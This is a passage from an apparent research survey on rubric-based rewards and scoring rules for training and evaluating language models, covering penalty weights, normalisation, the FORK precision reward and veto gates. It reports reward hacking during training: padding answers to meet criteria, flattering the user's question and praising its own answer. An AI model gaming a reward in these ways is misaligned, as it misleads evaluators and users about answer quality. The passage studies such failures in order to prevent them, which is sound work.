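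For instance, if the original answers failed 90 expert criteria and the edited answers met ten more than the originals, the transfer would be 11%. Rubrics written by Opus-5 had this transfer rate, the only statistically significant gain. Passing every criterion from Qwen3.8-27B did not improve answers on the physicians' rubric.

Skalnes and colleagues then changed one criterion at a time. Between 82% and 87% of the generated criteria that the original answers failed could be satisfied without changing any physician criterion from fail to pass.

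Losses on the generated criteria carried over to the physician criteria much more readily than gains did. When GPT-5.6-Terra edited the answers to fail every generated criterion, they lost between 55% and 70% of the physician criteria they had previously met. Skalnes and colleagues conclude that generated rubrics are more useful for detecting when answers get worse than as targets for improvement. However, part of this contrast may come from the amount of text removed. These edits cut answers to 42% of their original length on average, and an answer cut that much will probably lose points on any sensible rubric.

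The small gain from passing matters most for training, and length does not explain it away. These edits made answers 46% longer on average, which left ample room to add what physicians wanted. But editing is only a stand-in for training, which can change an answer in ways that a minimal edit does not. The contrast between passing and failing also did not appear for Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Grok 4.20, two of the models whose answers Skalnes and colleagues edited.

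### Why resemblance to expert criteria is not enough

Researchers usually judge a generated rubric by how closely its criteria match an expert's in meaning, or by whether the two rubrics give similar scores to the same answers. The three generators in the editing experiment looked respectable on these measures, scoring between 0.3 and 0.75 on scales where 1 is the best possible, with few clear differences between them. Neither measure revealed that meeting the generated criteria would barely improve an answer.

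Similar meaning is a loose test because two criteria can share a subject and require different things. A model would probably rate "Emphasises the importance of the filing deadline" as similar to "States that the deadline is nine days away," but the polished answer could meet the first criterion while telling the client that there is a year to file. The measured overlap also depends heavily on how the researcher defines a match. Skalnes and colleagues found overlap of around 0.5 under a broad definition and as little as 0.1 when one criterion had to follow logically from the other.

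Similar scores can also mislead when a rubric relies on two qualities appearing together. A careful lawyer tends to discuss remedies and get the deadline right, so a rubric that checks only for remedies might rank a mixed set of answers quite sensibly. But a model can learn to add a paragraph on remedies to every answer without getting the deadline right any more often.

Expert criteria are also an imperfect reference, because the physicians' rubrics contained a good deal of repetition. For 53% of the physician criteria that an answer met, editing the answer to fail that criterion also made it fail at least one other in the same rubric. In the labour example, several criteria reward arranging transport to a better-equipped hospital. Additive scoring then counts much the same advice more than once, and a generated rubric that copied the physicians' perfectly would have the same problem.

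To show that a criterion is valid, a developer needs evidence that changing an answer to meet it improves the answer. The most direct test would be to show professionals the answer before and after the change and ask which version they would rather give to a client or patient.

### The limits of specific criteria

A specific criterion can still reward an answer for merely mentioning a fact. Suppose an answer tells the client to spend the next month collecting documents and adds at the end that the deadline is nine days away. The answer meets the rewritten criterion A, although a client who followed the advice would lose the claim. The expert can prevent this by writing the decision into the criterion: "Advises filing within nine days, before gathering further evidence."

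Some of PRBench's criteria have the same weakness. Its rubric on bank liquidity gives ten points for including at least three numerical early warning triggers. The criterion lists examples but does not require triggers that would warn the bank in time. Another criterion gives six points for mentioning at least two of four kinds of payment cutoff. A model could learn to supply such items without working out which ones matter for that bank.

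Specific wording can also penalise sound work that takes a different approach. The same liquidity rubric gives ten points for naming all four of its recommended steps, one of which is portfolio rotation or asset sales. A treasurer who could meet the shock with the other three would get no points for them. In the wiretapping task, the rubric treats mentioning "pretrial motions or defenses", such as suppressing evidence, as critically detrimental. But the rubric's favoured defence, a motion to dismiss the charge, is itself a pretrial motion, so a judge who read the criterion literally could penalise the recommended answer.

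This problem affected DeCE's measure of precision. A lawyer can often support a point with several valid authorities, and a gold answer names only some of them, so a correct citation may count as unsupported. This is one reason Yu and colleagues gave recall more weight than precision. Some of the points marked unsupported in Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers may therefore have been sound.

Rubric writers can add "or another controlling authority" to a criterion, much as DeCE's reviewers did when they allowed for alternative precedents. But the judge must then know which authorities are controlling, and a main reason to write specific criteria is to spare the judge such decisions. If a question has only a few defensible answers, listing them is safer.

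The expert time required limits how many tasks can have their own criteria. Yu and colleagues say an expert can need up to an hour to prepare or evaluate one legal example. At an hour each, the 12,519 medical prompts that Mahmoud and colleagues used for training would occupy one full-time expert for more than six years. Expert-written criteria are therefore practical for a benchmark of a few hundred or a few thousand tasks, but much less so for training. *Thomson* (2026), a later report from DeCE's developers, describes the method as requiring no hand-written rubric, but attorneys still have to write the gold answers.

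The training experiments described earlier are the clearest sign that specificity alone does not close the gap. Mahmoud and colleagues gave every prompt its own rubric, and training still produced answers that judges without the rubric liked less. The model did not have the criteria for a new question, but it could learn to cover more of what such criteria tend to require.

Those rubrics were machine-generated, so the experiment does not show whether a model trained on expert-written criteria would have done better. Having experts write the criteria would not remove every weakness. An answer that gives the nine-day deadline correctly but misstates what the client has to prove would still earn both points under the rewritten criterion A.

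## Penalty items for harmful errors

Under the rewritten criterion A, the polished answer loses two points for failing to say that nine days remain. It would lose the same two points if it never mentioned a deadline. A client who reads nothing about a deadline may still ask a lawyer about it, but one who reads that there is a year to file has a reason to wait. Positive criteria cannot separate these cases because they can only withhold credit. A penalty item subtracts points when the answer makes the harmful statement.

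### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose the author adds a sixth item, F: "Tells the client that there is more time than nine days." The judge marks it true for the polished answer and false for the short one. The denominator stays at 10 because additive scoring divides only by the sum of the positive weights. If F's weight is -1, the polished answer scores 7/10 and the short one 8/10. If it is -5, the polished answer drops to 3/10.

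Either penalty weight puts the answers in the right order, but new criteria can easily reverse that order under the smaller one. The rubric's author might later add three criteria worth one point each for mentioning mediation, court fees and keeping copies of letters. In the last two rows of this table, only the polished answer mentions them.

| Rubric (invented example) | Polished answer, wrong deadline | Short answer, right deadline |
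|---|---|---|
| A rewritten, no penalty | 8/10 | 8/10 |
| Penalty of 1 | 7/10 | 8/10 |
| Penalty of 5 | 3/10 | 8/10 |
| Penalty of 1, three easy mentions added | 10/13 | 8/13 |
| Penalty of 5, three easy mentions added | 6/13 | 8/13 |

With the easy mentions, the polished answer earns 11 positive points and the short answer earns eight, so the penalty must exceed three to keep the polished answer behind. If the rubric rewarded three more such mentions, the polished answer would lead 9/16 to 8/16 even with a penalty of five. Rubric authors therefore have to compare a penalty with the points that an answer containing the error can still earn. In a long enough rubric, minor credit will outweigh any fixed deduction, so some designers use gates instead.

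### Four ways of weighting faults

Rubric collections differ in how they charge for a fault and in what they divide the total by:

| Collection | Weight for good content | Weight for faults | Score divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Up to 10 | Down to -10 | Positive points |
| PRBench | 1 to 10 | -1 to -10 | Positive points |
| WHBench | 2 to 6 for passing a criterion | -1 to -5 for failing the same criterion | Full range, after a shift |
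| *Rubrics as Rewards* | 0.3, 0.7 or 1.0 | 0.9 for avoiding the fault | All weights |

HealthBench and PRBench let experts name a fault specific to the task and deduct as many points for it as they award for the most important content. *WHBench* (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026) instead uses 23 generic criteria, which it applied to 22 models' answers to 47 questions about women's health. Each criterion adds points when an answer passes and subtracts points when it fails. An answer gains six points for avoiding unsafe advice and loses five for failing to avoid it. On a formatting criterion, it gains two or loses one.

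Raw totals run from -58 to 92, which Maurya and colleagues convert to a percentage:

score = (raw total + 58) ÷ 150

The added 58 points cancel the deductions. A pass-or-fail criterion that awards six points or deducts five becomes one that awards eleven or zero, so the penalty acts as a heavier positive weight. An answer that gives unsafe advice but passes everything else still scores 139/150, or 92.7%, and the benchmark labels any answer at 80% or above "Correct". An answer with unsafe advice will usually fail other criteria too, but it could still score 82% if it also reached the wrong core conclusion and contained a factual error. This arithmetic does not support Maurya and colleagues' claim that their weights ensure a well-formatted but dangerous answer cannot score well.

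Their separate harm rate is more informative. It is the share of answers that contain unsafe advice or an unsafe omission, regardless of total score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had nearly the same average score (67.1% and 66.8%) but harm rates of 27.0% and 47.5%. The main judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which graded its own answers along with the others, without seeing the models' names. This makes the comparison between the two models less reliable, but similar totals can still hide different amounts of harm.

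*Rubrics as Rewards* used language models to write its criteria and classify them as essential, important, optional or pitfall. The model that wrote a rubric gave essential criteria a weight of 5 and pitfalls a weight of -1 or -2. For training with a weighted sum, the researchers replaced those weights with 1.0 for essential criteria and 0.9 for pitfalls. This change raised the size of a pitfall's weight from at most two-fifths of an essential criterion's to nine-tenths.

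### What to divide the score by

With a 5-point penalty added to the original five-criterion example, the positive weights add up to 10 and the absolute weights to 15. A designer can avoid negative scores by adding five points to every total before dividing by 15. Rewording F as "Does not tell the client that there is more time than nine days" and awarding five points for meeting it has the same effect.

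| Method | Polished answer | Short answer | Empty answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by positive weights | 3/10 (30%) | 8/10 (80%) | 0/10 (0%) |
| Divide by all absolute weights | 8/15 (53%) | 13/15 (87%) | 5/15 (33%) |

Both methods rank the two answers in the same order, but the second shrinks the gap between them from 50 percentage points to 33. It also gives an empty page a third of the marks because the page contains no false deadline. On a benchmark that averages many tasks, the second method makes harmful errors count for less and weak answers look better than they are. On WHBench, the lowest average, 35.2%, corresponds to a raw total of about -5, and the highest, 72.1%, to about 50 points out of a possible 92.

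The choice may not matter in training. These studies mostly use GRPO or a close variant, which has the model write several answers to one prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the spread. Adding the same number to every answer's score and then dividing all the scores by a larger number therefore leaves the result practically unchanged. Setting negative scores to zero would matter, because the model would then receive the same reward for a bad answer and a much worse one.

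### Wording that reverses a penalty

A negative weight works only if the criterion is true when the answer has the fault. "Tells the client that more than nine days remain" meets that condition. "Does not mention that nine days remain" also meets it on a literal reading, but it is easy to misread. A judge might see that the short answer handles the nine-day deadline correctly and mark the item as met. The short answer would then lose five points and score 3/10, while the polished answer would keep its 8/10.

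The instructions that *Rubrics as Rewards* gave its rubric-writing model invited this confusion. They required each pitfall to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends" and to have a negative weight. Two of the published examples run in opposite directions:

- A question about treating a patient's acidosis has a pitfall worth -1 for an answer that does not mention the risk of correcting the problem too quickly. Read literally, it deducts a point from answers that leave out the warning, as intended.
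- A question about the solubility of boric acid has a pitfall, also worth -1, which states that the answer must not make a particular mistaken assumption. Read literally, an answer that avoids the mistake meets the criterion and loses a point.

For the weighted sum, the researchers say they phrased pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation," and gave them positive weights. The boric acid item already fits this scheme. The acidosis item would need rewriting, because a positive weight would reward answers for omitting the warning. The generated rubric for the labour question, described earlier, had a similar flaw, giving negative weights to good behaviour.

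One remedy is to tell the judge what the verdict means. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) told their judge that "satisfied" means the student made the mistake when the item is a pitfall, and performed the step when it is a recommended step. A rubric author can also state the fault directly, then score one short test answer with the fault and one without to check that only the first loses points.

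### Whether expert weights follow importance

Setting a penalty takes judgement about how much an error matters, and experts may misjudge the relative importance of criteria. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, examined 60 rubrics written by human experts. Half came from GDPval, a benchmark of work products from real occupations, and half from Terminal-Bench, a set of technical tasks at a computer's command line. Five raters voted on whether each criterion was essential, and a standard formula from educational measurement turned the votes into a score:

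content validity ratio = (essential votes − 2.5) ÷ 2.5

A criterion with five votes has a ratio of 1, one with three has 0.2 and one with none has -1. If an expert's weights follow importance, heavier criteria should have higher ratios. On average they did, but weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.195. The correlation was negative in 10 of the 48 rubrics where it could be calculated, so in those the panel tended to consider heavier criteria less essential. It could not be calculated in the other 12 because the panel rated every criterion the same.

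GPT-5.5 played all five personas on the panel, including a medical director of an ambulance service and an interventional cardiologist. Where the personas and the human author disagree, the author may be right. Five votes also allow only six possible ratios, so a rubric with few criteria could show a negative correlation by chance. The result is a reason to have real specialists review the ten rubrics, but it does not prove that the weights are wrong.

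Aich and colleagues also calculated that an answer failing only the lowest-weighted essential criterion would keep, on average, 95% of the score. That figure depends less on the exact ranking of criteria, because in a rubric with many items almost any single failure lowers the score only slightly. The analysis did not distinguish positive from negative weights, so it does not show whether experts set penalties in particular too low.

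### What happens when training includes pitfalls

*Rubrics as Rewards* tested whether pitfalls improve a trained model. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts with generated rubrics, then tested it on 1,000 other prompts. It scored 37.2% both with the full rubrics and with the pitfalls removed. Using only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so the other positive criteria helped somewhat.

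The researchers suggest that the generated pitfalls were too vague or irrelevant, because writing a good one requires predicting how a model will fail. The test may also have missed a benefit, because most of HealthBench's weight goes to including content, so a model that made fewer errors without adding content might score only slightly higher.

Xie and colleagues got a different result in mathematics. They had GPT-5 solve each problem several times, sorted the solutions by whether they reached the known answer, and asked the model to write criteria by comparing the two groups. The criteria included recommended steps, pitfalls, and bonuses for especially good approaches. Because the pitfalls came from this comparison, they described mistakes that had actually occurred.

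The experiment compared two ways of applying the reward. One gave the whole response a single score, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*. The other had a judge link each criterion to a numbered step in the solution and applied the credit or deduction only to that step. The table gives the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model on six sets of maths problems. The whole-response figures for single types are calculated from the differences Xie and colleagues report.

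| Criteria used in training | Reward for the whole response | Reward for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended steps only | 68.53% | 71.39% |
| Pitfalls only | 67.69% | 71.97% |
| Bonuses only | 68.00% | 70.89% |
| All three | 68.96% | 72.53% |

A run with no rubric, which rewarded only the final answer and its format, reached 67.26%. Pitfalls barely improved on that when the deduction applied to the whole response, but they were the most useful single type when it applied to the faulty step. This is probably because a deduction for the whole response also discourages everything the model got right in it. The types differ by only about one point, so their order could be chance, but step-by-step rewards did better in every row.

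This method is harder to apply to legal or medical advice, because there is no known answer for sorting good attempts from bad and errors are not always confined to one numbered step. Xie and colleagues tested it only on maths and programming.

### Charging for every unneeded or false sentence

A penalty item works only if someone has thought of the error. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tried to remove that requirement with a reward called FORK, which checks every sentence of an answer whether or not a criterion mentions its content. The procedure has four steps:

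1. A language model splits the answer into units of about one sentence each and discards greetings, headings and transitions.
2. For each criterion the answer meets, the grader picks out the units that contribute to meeting it. Each criterion has one point of credit, which those units share equally.
3. The grader looks at the credit each unit has collected and sets a threshold for that answer. Units at or above the threshold count as necessary.
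4. Separately, the grader decides whether each unit is factually correct.

If four sentences all tell a patient to see a doctor, and one criterion asks for that advice, each sentence gets a quarter of a point. Repetition therefore lowers the credit per sentence. The reward combines two figures:

precision = units that are both necessary and correct ÷ all units

recall = weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of the criteria

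reward = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

Recall is the ordinary additive score for a rubric without penalties. When β is 1, recall and precision count equally, and when β is above 1, recall counts for more. Setting β to 2 gives the F2 formula from the DeCE study. Unlike a simple average, the formula keeps the reward low when either recall or precision is low, so a model cannot make up for padding by covering more criteria. When Ryu and colleagues tried a simple average, recall fell from 32.5% to 26.2%, while precision rose only from 53.2% to 55.3%.

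Without the penalty item, the polished answer's recall under the rewritten criterion A is 0.8. Suppose it has ten sentences, of which six are necessary and correct, three are padding and one gives the false deadline. Its precision is 0.6 and, with β at 1, its reward is 0.69. The false deadline now lowers the reward even though no criterion names it. But deleting the three padding sentences would raise the reward to 0.83, and correcting the deadline would raise it to 0.82. FORK penalizes a sentence that loses the case about as much as a sentence of padding, so a designer still needs weights or penalties to distinguish serious errors.

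### FORK against other rewards

Ryu and colleagues trained the same model on the same medical prompts as Mahmoud and colleagues. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B supplied every reward, and GPT-5.4 evaluated the results. The win rate is how often GPT-5.4, judging without a rubric, preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

Three of the alternatives kept the additive score and changed the rubric. OnlineRubrics adds criteria during training by comparing the current model's answers with those of a reference model, in this case the untrained model. "Universal criteria" adds two items to every rubric, which require that every part of the answer is needed and that every claim is correct. "Heavier absence weights" has the grader raise the weight of any criterion about avoiding something, so that a violation lowers the score by at least as much as further content could raise it.

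Holistic preference replaces the sum with a single comparison. The grader considers coverage, correctness and necessity together, and awards the new answer 1 if it beats the untrained model's, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The remaining alternatives are versions of FORK that measure precision differently. In one, the grader judges whether each sentence is necessary. The other two use lists of faults written for each prompt, either before training or anew at every step.

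| Reward | Recall | Precision | Win rate | Length (characters) | Win rate on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 | – |
| Standard additive score | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 | 7.1% |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 8,736 | 22.1% |
| Universal criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 | 18.5% |
| Heavier absence weights | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 | 6.3% |
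| Holistic preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 | 71.6% |
| FORK, direct necessity check | 33.8% | 47.7% | 44.0% | 4,312 | 63.4% |
| FORK, faults listed before training | 38.0% | 35.1% | 20.7% | 6,748 | 32.6% |
| FORK, faults listed at each step | 36.8% | 39.3% | 14.3% | 6,699 | 14.0% |
| FORK (β = 1) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 | 74.1% |

The paper's abstract describes the medical win rate as rising from 10.6% to 68.0% and the HealthBench win rate as rising from 22.1% to 74.1%. The lower figure in each pair is the win rate for OnlineRubrics. The standard score had even lower win rates, at 3.1% and 7.1%.

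The result for heavier absence weights matters most for penalty items, since raising the weight on avoiding an error effectively raises the penalty for making it. Heavier weights helped slightly on the medical prompts and not at all on HealthBench, and the answers stayed almost four times as long as the untrained model's. One reason for the small effect is that the training rubrics contain few criteria for avoiding errors, as the earlier count by Mahmoud and colleagues showed, and a heavier weight can't penalize an error that no criterion covers. The grader also chose the weights separately for each answer, so this did not test fixed penalties set by an expert. None of the alternatives used ordinary negative weights.

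The two universal criteria covered every possible error but still did not work, probably because they are all-or-nothing. An answer of 8,000 characters almost certainly contains something false or unneeded, so it fails both items, and removing one bad sentence changes neither result. FORK's precision rises a little with each bad sentence removed, which gives the model something to learn from at every stage.

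Ryu and colleagues also measured how many of the rubrics' existing criteria about avoiding faults were met. The untrained model met 40.4% of them. Standard training lowered this to 37.2% and the universal criteria lowered it to 34.0%, while FORK with β at 1.25 raised it to 42.9%. That version had nearly the same recall as the standard score, 35.8%, with a precision of 49.0%.

FORK mostly prevented training from reducing accuracy, but it did not make the model more accurate than the untrained one. On the rubric-free scale from 1 to 7, the untrained model scored 4.90 for factual correctness, the standard-trained model 3.77 and the FORK model 4.81. The FORK model's answers were rated more complete than the untrained model's (5.73 against 4.83) and safer (6.06 against 5.46). In science, where fewer alternatives were tested, the win rate was 38.6% for the standard score, 42.5% with universal criteria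 and 61.5% for FORK with β at 1.25.

How impressive these win rates are depends on the judge's instructions. GPT-5.4 used the prompt from the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, which tells the judge to count errors and mark down padding. FORK rewards the model for avoiding exactly those things. Ryu and colleagues therefore repeated part of the medical comparison with a different prompt:

| Reward | First prompt | Second prompt | HealthBench, first prompt | HealthBench, second prompt |
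|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic preference | 65.4% | 80.8% | 71.6% | 89.4% |
| FORK, direct necessity check | 44.0% | 84.6% | 63.4% | 87.3% |
| FORK, faults listed before training | 20.7% | 88.6% | 32.6% | 80.3% |
| FORK, faults listed at each step | 14.3% | 65.2% | 14.0% | 53.4% |
| FORK (β = 1) | 68.0% | 84.8% | 74.1% | 88.6% |

The version with faults listed before training rose from 20.7% under the first prompt to 88.6% under the second, overtaking FORK with β at 1. On HealthBench, holistic preference moved slightly ahead of it. Ryu and colleagues did not retest the standard score, OnlineRubrics, universal criteria or heavier absence weights with the second prompt because their win rates were already so low. But those four results might also have changed a great deal. The evidence that FORK beats the untrained model is fairly robust, but its lead over the other methods is less certain.

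### Whether judges detect faults as well as inclusions

One might expect judges to make more mistakes when looking for errors than when looking for required content, because they have to check every sentence to rule out errors but need only one passage to confirm that the content is there.

When Ryu and colleagues chose a grader, they compared five candidates with the majority verdict of three frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. The figures are correlations, on which 1 is perfect agreement:

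| Candidate grader | Criterion met | Sentence correct | Sentence necessary | Better answer overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.591 | 0.350 | 0.348 | 0.796 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.606 | 0.677 | 0.563 | 0.825 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.639 | 0.579 | 0.447 | 0.846 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0.735 | 0.542 | 0.575 | 0.849 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.719 | 0.703 | 0.534 | 0.853 |

Three of the five models were clearly worse at spotting false sentences than at deciding whether an answer met a criterion. The grader used in training was almost equally good at both, and gpt-oss-120b was better at spotting false sentences. Fault detection varies more between models than judging criteria does, so a developer cannot assume that a judge chosen for its accuracy on ordinary criteria will be reliable on penalties. All five had difficulty judging necessity, which is why Ryu and colleagues replaced the direct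 question with shared credit.

The comparison used only 40 answers, all from the untrained model, and its reference was other language models, so it could not detect errors that all the models would miss. The WHBench study provides similar, tentative evidence. Its two judges agreed less on safety (Cohen's kappa between 0.29 and 0.45) than on completeness (0.50), although the safety criteria also include some things an answer should contain.

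An unreliable judge weakens a penalty in two ways. It misses some faulty answers, and it wrongly penalises some sound ones. On average, the penalty separates the two kinds of answer by:

effective penalty = weight × (share of faulty answers penalised − share of sound answers penalised)

Suppose a judge catches the false deadline 70% of the time and wrongly reports it in 10% of sound answers. A penalty of 5 then shifts the average gap between the flawed answer and a sound one by 5 × (0.7 − 0.1), or 3 points. In the example with three easy mentions, the polished answer leads by 3 points, so the two answers would tie on average. A larger penalty increases this shift, but each false alarm then takes more points from a sound answer.

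Specific wording should reduce both kinds of mistake, because a judge applying item F only has to find the statement about time and compare it with nine days.

### Why errors are hard to list in advance

An answer can get a single deadline wrong in many ways. It could say that the client has a year, that negotiating with the other side pauses the deadline, that a letter to the court is enough, or that the deadline applies only to companies. Item F covers the first error and perhaps the second. The other two could just as easily lose the case, but a rubric author who had never seen a client or a model make those mistakes might not think of them.

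Starting from known failures helps. Maurya and colleagues designed each of their 47 questions around one type of failure, such as an outdated guideline or a wrong dose, and told the judge which failure to look for. For example, a question about folic acid tests whether the model changes the dose for a patient taking valproate, an epilepsy drug.

Training can produce failures that neither experts nor the untrained model would show. In one example from Ryu and colleagues, a model trained on the standard score was asked whether allergies cause coughing. It answered, signed off with "Stay well!" and its own name, and then began the answer again several times. In a science example, the model correctly calculated the work done by a force around a closed loop as 2π. It then added a verification step claiming that the force was of a kind that does no work around a closed loop, but still gave 2π as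 its final answer. A rubric that checked only the calculation and the result would give that answer full marks.

Writing new lists of faults during training did not solve the problem in this study. When new lists were made at every step, the grader criticised the current model's own answers, so the lists could in principle describe whatever had just gone wrong. This approach had the lowest win rate of any FORK version under both prompts, lower than using lists written once before training.

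## Scoring rules that stop minor points from offsetting a serious error

A 5-point penalty puts the polished answer behind the short one, but six easy mentions worth a point each put it ahead again. Offsetting a loss on one criterion with gains on others is called compensation.

Strength in one part of a response can often reasonably offset weakness in another. A thorough explanation of the claim, for example, can make up for a thin passage on the evidence. Offsetting becomes a problem when the rest of the advice is useful only if one decision is right. *Rubrics as Rewards*, in its instructions for writing rubrics, describes an essential criterion as one whose "omission invalidates the response." Yet under its training weights, meeting two additional "important" criteria (1.4 in total) outweighs missing an essential one (1.0).

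### Gates, caps, thresholds and groups

A designer can limit how far minor points offset a serious error in four ways. A gate on the whole score gives zero to any answer that tells the client there are more than nine days left. A cap limits such an answer to at most a fixed share of the credit, such as 40%. A minimum threshold gives no credit to any answer whose total falls below a set level, such as 50%. Grouping awards the points for a set of criteria only if the answer meets all of them.

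For the grouped version, suppose the deadline (A), the next steps (E) and the penalty item (F) form one group with a combined weight of 8. Item F changes from a penalty to a requirement to avoid the false statement. The elements of the claim (B), remedies (C) and weak evidence (D) form a second group with a combined weight of 7. In the last two columns of the table, only the polished answer contains the six easy mentions, which form a third group under the grouping rule.

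| Rule (invented example) | Polished answer | Short answer | Polished, six mentions added | Short, six mentions added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 5 only | 3/10 (30%) | 8/10 (80%) | 9/16 (56%) | 8/16 (50%) |
| Gate on the false deadline | 0% | 80% | 0% | 50% |
| Penalty, plus a cap of 40% | 30% | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| Penalty, plus a minimum of 50% | 0% | 80% | 56% | 50% |
| Groups | 7/15 (47%) | 8/15 (53%) | 13/21 (62%) | 8/21 (38%) |

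Only the gate and the cap keep the answers in the right order after more items are added to the rubric. The threshold fails because it applies to the total, which easy points can raise. Grouping fails because the group scores are still added together, so the polished answer can make up for scoring lower in one group by scoring higher in the others.

Even before the extra mentions are counted, grouping leaves the short answer only a point ahead, because it loses all the points in its second group for omitting remedies. Putting remedies in their own group widens the lead to 13/15 against 7/15. A group should therefore contain only criteria that are of little use without one another. Remedies should be separate from evidence because a client can act on sound advice about the evidence without knowing what a court might award.

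The gate has a gap too, because an answer that never mentions the deadline doesn't trigger it. If that answer covers everything else, it scores 8/10, the same as the short answer. To close the gap, the designer has to require the right advice as well as forbid the wrong advice.

### Compensatory and conjunctive standards in examinations

Examiners who assess people face the same choice. Under a compensatory standard, a candidate passes on the total score, so a strong result in one part can offset a weak one in another. Under a conjunctive standard, the candidate must reach a minimum in every part. Some examinations combine the two by requiring both an overall pass mark and a minimum number of parts passed.

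Clinical examinations also apply the idea to single items. In an objective structured clinical examination, candidates move through a series of short stations, each with a task such as taking a history from an actor playing a patient. An examiner marks each performance, often against a checklist. Examiners may designate some items as critical actions, which a candidate must perform to pass the station, whatever their total score. Asking about allergies before prescribing penicillin is an obvious choice. Without this rule, a candidate who forgets to ask could make up the points by greeting the patient warmly and explaining the side effects.

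A candidate who misses a critical action in this sense fails that station but keeps the marks from the others. In the legal example, the equivalent would be "Advises filing within nine days," and missing it would void the credit for that question but not for the rest of the benchmark.

Conjunctive standards increase the number of competent candidates who fail by accident. If each of five parts wrongly fails 5% of competent candidates, and those errors are independent, 23% of competent candidates fail at least one part. A critical action is especially prone to such errors because its score depends on a single observation, whereas scoring errors on a long checklist partly cancel out.

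### A threshold based on physicians' answers

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, brought a minimum threshold into AI evaluation. Their benchmark has 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 criteria of equal weight. An answer gets no credit until it meets ten of them, and its credit then rises evenly:

credit = (criteria met − 9) ÷ 21, with a minimum of zero

Zheng and colleagues based the threshold on the performance of a reference group, a practice used to set pass marks in examinations. Physicians answered 285 of the cases, and other physicians marked the answers. The answers met 10.19 criteria on average, which the team rounded to ten. But the median was nine, so at least half of the physicians' answers would score zero.

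The 11 language models tested met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria on average, but scored 17.8% to 32.9% with the threshold applied. Much of this difference comes from the formula, though Zheng and colleagues interpret it as a gap in clinical coverage. A model that met 15 of the 30 criteria in every case would drop from 50% to 29%.

They also describe the threshold as conjunctive, but an answer can pass by meeting any ten criteria. It could meet 20 and still miss the emergency. The benchmark has no penalties, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that its equal weights cannot reflect how serious an error is. The threshold does stop a few scattered points from counting as partial success, but it does not ensure that an answer meets a decisive criterion.

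### Vetoes in training

Developers who train models on rubrics use gates mainly against tricks that raise the score. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, call their gate a veto because failing one critical dimension cancels the reward from all the others. They examined answers with suspiciously high rewards from early training runs and found two recurring habits, opening with praise for the user's question and commending the answer's own quality. In later training, an answer with either habit received a reward of zero.

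Huang and colleagues credit this defence with preventing sudden jumps in reward and allowing longer training. They compared it with earlier runs that had no such defence, so the result doesn't show whether an ordinary penalty for the same habits would have worked as well as the veto. The veto suits training better than evaluation, because on a benchmark it would give zero to correct advice about the nine-day deadline if the answer began with "Great question."

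Other methods use gates with different reach:

- *CARE* (2026) multiplies the ordinary score by the verdicts on a set of criteria designed to block reward hacking. Each verdict is 1 or 0, so a single violation makes the whole reward zero.
- *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, withdraws credit for a correct final answer as well as for the positive criteria when the judge confirms a pitfall.
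- *RUBAS* (2026), on the safety of AI agents, confines the damage. Breaking a strict criterion gives a penalty score to the dimension it belongs to and leaves the other dimensions alone.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, divide criteria into essential ones, which cover content an answer must include, and additional ones. An answer receives zero reward if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. Additional criteria can raise the score only after the answer has passed this test. Their models scored between 0.8 and 1.7 points higher, averaged over 15 visual benchmarks, than models trained only on whether the final answer was right. The method also changed how the judge checked criteria and scaled their scores, so the gain cannot be attributed to the zero-reward rule.

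*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) takes a less drastic approach, using a graph to record how a question's criteria depend on one another. If an answer probably fails one criterion, the method lowers the answer's credit for any criteria that depend on it. In the legal example, a designer could make credit for the passage on remedies depend on the deadline, because a court cannot order a remedy for a client who files too late. However, someone has to identify these dependencies for every rubric, and if one is missed, the answer keeps the credit.

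### Groups that follow the stages of a consultation

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* most directly tests whether changing the scoring rule, but not the criteria, produces better answers. Its method, ProRubric, is based on the view that clinical standards work in stages. In an urgent case, a doctor rules out the dangerous causes, arranges tests and decides where the patient should go. Doing something else well in the same stage cannot make up for a failure there.

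Before training, a language model sorts the 20 to 30 criteria for each prompt into two to five groups. The formula is:

group result = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

score = Σ(W × group result) ÷ ΣW

Here q is 1 if the answer complies with a criterion and 0 if it doesn't. For a penalty item, complying means avoiding the fault. W is the sum of the weights in a group, ignoring minus signs. If q is 0 for any criterion in a group, the group's result is 0.

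When a group of criteria earns its weight only if all of them are met, the gain from learning to meet one criterion depends on how often the model meets the others. Suppose a group has three criteria and the model meets each of the first two half the time, independently. Learning to meet the third reliably adds a quarter of the group's weight to the expected score. If the model already meets the first two every time, it adds the full weight. Under additive scoring, the gain is the criterion's own weight in both cases.

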